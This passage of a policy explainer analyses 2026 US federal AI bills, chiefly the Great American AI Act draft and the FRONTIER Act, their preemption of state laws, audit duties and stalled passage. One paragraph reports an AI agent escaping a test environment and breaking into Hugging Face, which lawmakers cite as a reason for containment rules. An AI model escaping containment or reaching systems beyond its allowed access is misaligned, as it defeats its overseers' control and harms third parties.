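Trahan's list also suggests that the clause reaches further than the essay says. SB 942 requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. A watermark appears in what a product generates after release, so the post-deployment exception would seem to protect the whole law. If Trahan's office believes the clause would override part of it anyway, a court could apply the same reading to other laws.

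### The best framework so far, but harmful overall

Despite his objections to preemption, Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI publicly proposed so far, partly because he thinks serious AI regulation may become necessary within a few years. He expects the federal government will have to do the regulating, and he argues that it needs time to build expertise.

Bullock also thinks federal rulemaking would make the duties stricter in practice. xAI complies with California's law by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only in general terms, and the state cannot realistically demand more. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum standard for these frameworks. In Illinois, AI companies will pay the auditors who inspect them, and Bullock fears that auditors will compete to be the least demanding. Companies would also pay their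 auditors under the federal plan, but CAISI could set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke auditors' licenses.

These advantages depend on a willing administration, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been skeptical of AI safety concerns. The three-year limit is another obstacle, because CAISI would have to hire staff, write regulations and license auditors before much of the system could work.

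Bullock also finds faults in the duties. A developer would have to hire an auditor but might not have to fix what the auditor found, because it would only have to describe the corrective actions it had taken, "if any". The whistleblower section protects people who report violations of federal law, but not those who reveal a serious danger that is legal. Trahan's office has signaled that it may be willing to correct both problems.

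Bullock judges the draft harmful overall because of its preemption. He worries less about existing state laws than about the laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models become more capable and their risks harder to deny. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so he fears the country could be left indefinitely with rules written for 2026. The expiry date weakens that argument, since states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing. Still, they would have lost three years, and developers could press Congress to renew the ban.

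Bullock proposes displacing a state law only where Congress enacts a federal equivalent. The federal audit, transparency and incident-reporting rules would replace their state counterparts, while AB 2013 would survive because the draft contains nothing like it. States could also keep regulating the smaller models that the federal duties do not cover. Bullock predicts that most AI safety advocates would support such a bill or stay neutral. However, the rules would be less uniform, because states could still write different ones on any part of development that Congress had not addressed.

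A court could also strike down the federal duties but leave the preemption in place. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls the lack of a severability clause the draft's most worrying problem. Such a clause specifies whether the rest of a statute stands if a court strikes down one part. If a developer persuaded a court that the disclosure duties violated the First Amendment, the judge would have to decide without guidance from the statute whether the ban on state laws should remain.

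### Objections and replies

The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The commission said the draft did not meet "the enormity" of the moment, in a statement quoted in McGuireWoods's *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock asked in response which existing bill did. The law firm Hooper Lundy reported that House Democrats were mainly concerned about preemption, while House Republicans worried about harm to innovation. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, also called preemption a "non-starter".

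For three years, states could not add a stricter deadline or a new kind of test for model development. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", which is accurate for model development. She overstated the loss when she said it traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return", because generally applicable laws would survive and developers would face real duties.

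Trahan had said the draft "protects workers", but the presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave it a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the industry at workers' expense. Employers would have to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. Most of the other labor provisions would fund data, forecasts and research. For instance, the draft would require a study of aid for workers who lose their jobs to AI but would not provide the aid itself.

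J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that without federal staff to enforce them, the duties were "just words on paper". Trahan's office says the federal government "isn't a single point of failure", pointing to the larger CAISI budget and to the state attorneys general, who could opt in to receive the reports and sue developers themselves. But under the draft, if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to stop until the federal case ended, and it could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

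Trahan's office also argues that the three-year limit would force Congress to stay engaged. In a June 4 press release from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, Houchin defended preemption itself, saying that fifty different state laws would hold American companies back against China and that states could still protect children. The industry group NetChoice generally supported the effort but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" that might expose trade secrets. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

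Obernolte presented the draft as a request for comments before a formal bill. He and Trahan later introduced a bill covering the part of the draft on independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

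## Why has no preemption bill passed, and what does the new Congress change?

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. It would have overridden far fewer state laws than their June draft, but Congress had not passed it by December. An ordinary preemption bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and few Democrats wanted to give up state laws. The sponsors also had little more than three months before the midterm elections. Democrats won both chambers in November, so from January they can block any bill that overrides stronger state laws, though President Trump can veto the bills they would rather pass.

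### What the committee did in 2026

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee. As of early September, LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), showed no further action.

Energy and Commerce was busy with other subjects. On July 21, two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, the committee advanced 29 other bills. Legis1, a news service that covers Congress, reported that the AI issue that worried both parties at that session was the electricity cost of data centers. On September 2 the committee took up ten more bills, on nuclear power, air pollution, railways, buses and battery recycling. Guthrie said the rail legislation would keep one state from being able to "dictate policy for the rest of the nation", according to the committee. He had similarly defended the 2025 AI moratorium as a fix for a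 patchwork of state rules, LAist reported at the time.

The committee had also worked on children's online safety. Congress Docket's *Full Committee Markup of Nine Bills* lists three such bills for a March 5 markup, where committee members amend and vote on legislation: the App Store Accountability Act, Sammy's Law, and the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act. A subcommittee had approved the first two by voice vote but split 14 to 10 on the privacy bill. The FRONTIER Act would let states keep their own laws protecting minors from AI.

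The Science Committee moved faster, passing ten AI bills on June 25. The committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists them. One, sponsored by Obernolte, would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, hoped the House would pass all ten before the end of this Congress, according to her office.

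Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Ten of them probably came from the Science Committee's package. The FRONTIER Act was not in that package, because its sponsors introduced it four weeks later. On September 16, the House passed a bill on data centers' energy costs, but it only requires state utility regulators to consider a new standard.

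### A narrower ban with no expiry date

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the parts of the June draft on the Commerce Department and had the same six sponsors. It kept the public safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and outside audits. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the auditors.

The heavier duties would depend on spending as well as revenue. A developer would count as "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside firm each year to check its compliance. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would count as "very large". It would also need a licensed auditor to judge whether its safeguards were good enough at least every six months.

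The bill also gave the Commerce Secretary a new emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the secretary found danger again. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day.

In return, states would lose some of their authority over AI developers. According to the bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, no state could adopt or enforce a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in any of three areas:

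- disclosure of how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, or of test results and model features that bear on those risks
- outside audits of that work
- reports to government about safety incidents

In a summary, Congressman Jay Obernolte's office names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, and control over their own AI purchases.

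This comes close to Bullock's proposal to displace state law only where Congress supplies an equivalent. California's training data law, AB 2013, would probably survive this time, since its disclosure requirements don't depend on catastrophic risk. A state could probably also require a vendor to test its hiring software for bias, even if the vendor had fine-tuned the model itself.

Bullock, a critic of the June draft, called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise released by Lori Trahan's office. He also predicted that passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". Several of those quoted in the release still had reservations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, for example, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

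Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made the same objection more forcefully. It said preemption would start immediately, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write the licensing rules, so Illinois could lose its audit requirement well before a federal auditor had inspected anyone. ARI also objected that the ban on state laws would never expire, unlike the one in the June draft.

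ARI's third complaint was that loose drafting could let the clause override laws that protect patients and consumers. The text supports this. The first two areas are tied to catastrophic risk, but the third covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and applies to models of any size. If a state required the maker of a diagnostic model to report errors that injured patients, the maker could argue that only Congress may require such reports. The state could respond by putting the duty on hospitals, because the bill lets states regulate those who use AI.

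California could also argue in court that the obligations in its existing law are not "new" and that the bill therefore leaves them alone. The sponsors plainly meant otherwise, but judges give more weight to a statute's words than to a summary.

### Why the bill stalled

Preemption began as a goal of Republican leaders, but their party never united behind it. Conservatives such as Chip Roy rejected it, and only three House Republicans sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Some Senate Republicans were working on other AI bills. John Kennedy of Louisiana was preparing a "kill switch" bill, and Josh Hawley of Missouri had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected neither bill to move soon.

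The White House also posed a difficulty for Republicans, because its March framework had opposed a new AI regulator and the FRONTIER Act would create something close to one. The bill would also let federal officials, including the president, restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency orders.

Democratic support was also thin. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat for a preemption bill before he persuaded Trahan, according to the Institute for Law & AI. House Democrats quickly rejected the June draft, but the sponsors narrowed the clause afterward, so that rejection does not prove that party leaders would have opposed the July version. Still, only three Democrats, including Trahan, put their names on the July version.

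Those numbers matter most in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats there, so reaching 60 votes would have taken at least seven Democrats.

On September 16, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organizations asked Senate leaders for minimum federal standards that states could exceed. They wrote that Congress should not eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signers included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Democrats had little reason to hurry, since the state laws they wanted to protect would stay in force if Congress did nothing.

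The sponsors had hoped that a security incident would speed up the bill. On July 21, two days before they introduced it, OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited the escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Her Democratic cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and wanted a bill that could pass this Congress, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office.

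The incident also gave lawmakers more to negotiate. Subramanyam pushed for a September markup and new language on containing AI systems, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. On September 16 Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders, which Trahan's office announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). That same day, seven weeks before the election, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, but saw no quick path to a law.

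### Trahan's revision and its rivals

On November 19, about two weeks after the election, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal floor. Under the July version, a very large developer had 14 days to tell its auditor what it would do about the auditor's recommendations, and the auditor then gave an opinion on whether that was adequate. The revision would also let the government order the developer to fix the problem.

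The Illinois audit requirement shows what the change to a floor would mean. From 2028, a frontier developer with $600 million in revenue that has spent $700 million on AI development over three years will need a yearly outside audit under Illinois law, because its revenue exceeds $500 million. The July bill would leave that company with no required audit, because it would stop Illinois from enforcing its rule and the company's spending is below the bill's $1 billion threshold. Under a federal floor, Illinois could keep requiring the audit.

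More companies could have fallen into this gap later. The July bill let the under secretary raise the spending and revenue thresholds by regulation, and each increase would have exempted companies from federal duties without restoring state authority over them. If federal law were only a floor, state law would still cover those companies.

The revision gives up the uniformity that Obernolte had bargained for. In July his office promised a national standard that would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations", and Trahan herself had promised developers a single standard. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new bill, though Trahan has said the two are still talking, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

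Two rival proposals appeared by December 4. Beyer, Sara Jacobs (D-CA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff (D-CA) introduced the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues call it a "remarkable shift" that neither bill, nor Trahan's revision, would preempt stronger state laws.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Main federal power | Republican sponsors |
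|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Binding rules for safety frameworks and audits | 3 |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Developer duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Emergency orders to suspend a model | 3 |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | No stronger state law | Orders to correct problems and block dangerous models | 0 |
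| SAFE AI Act, draft | No stronger state law | Binding safety standards, with government evaluators inside companies | 1 |
| MONITOR Act | No stronger state law | Approval before release | 0 |

Keeping state law in force matters most for the SAFE AI Act because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem. In the meantime, California, New York and Illinois could still enforce their own rules, which the July FRONTIER Act would not have allowed.

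The MONITOR Act could lead to a different kind of dispute. If the Commerce Department approved a model and a state then banned it as too dangerous, the developer could argue that the ban conflicted with the federal approval. Courts sometimes accept such arguments even when Congress has tried to preserve state law. In 2000, the Supreme Court held that a federal car safety standard blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag, although the statute contained a savings clause. State reporting and audit rules would be less vulnerable to this argument, because a company can follow them and still release an approved model.

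### What the election changes

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Sponsors can reintroduce their proposals in the next Congress, but committees have to start again. Republicans keep control until this Congress ends. Their leaders could still try to add preemption to the annual defense bill, as they did in 2025, though they would again need Democratic votes in the Senate.

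Guthrie will then lose the chairmanship of Energy and Commerce to a Democrat. The post customarily goes to the party's most senior member on the committee, who in this Congress is Frank Pallone of New Jersey. The new chair can refuse to schedule a bill that overrides state laws, and Democratic leaders can keep one off the floor in either chamber. Such a bill could therefore pass only in a deal that Democrats accepted.

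Passing a federal minimum standard that states can exceed is much harder than blocking a bill that limits what states can require. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favor light regulation. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

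The White House has moved toward outside oversight. Hashim and colleagues report that its task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. They add that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If the White House now accepts audits and checks before release, its remaining dispute with Democrats may be mostly about state law. To sign a bill that set only a minimum standard for states, Trump would have to give up much of his demand for a standard that overrides conflicting state laws.

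New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins. Developers will have to comply with both while Congress negotiates.
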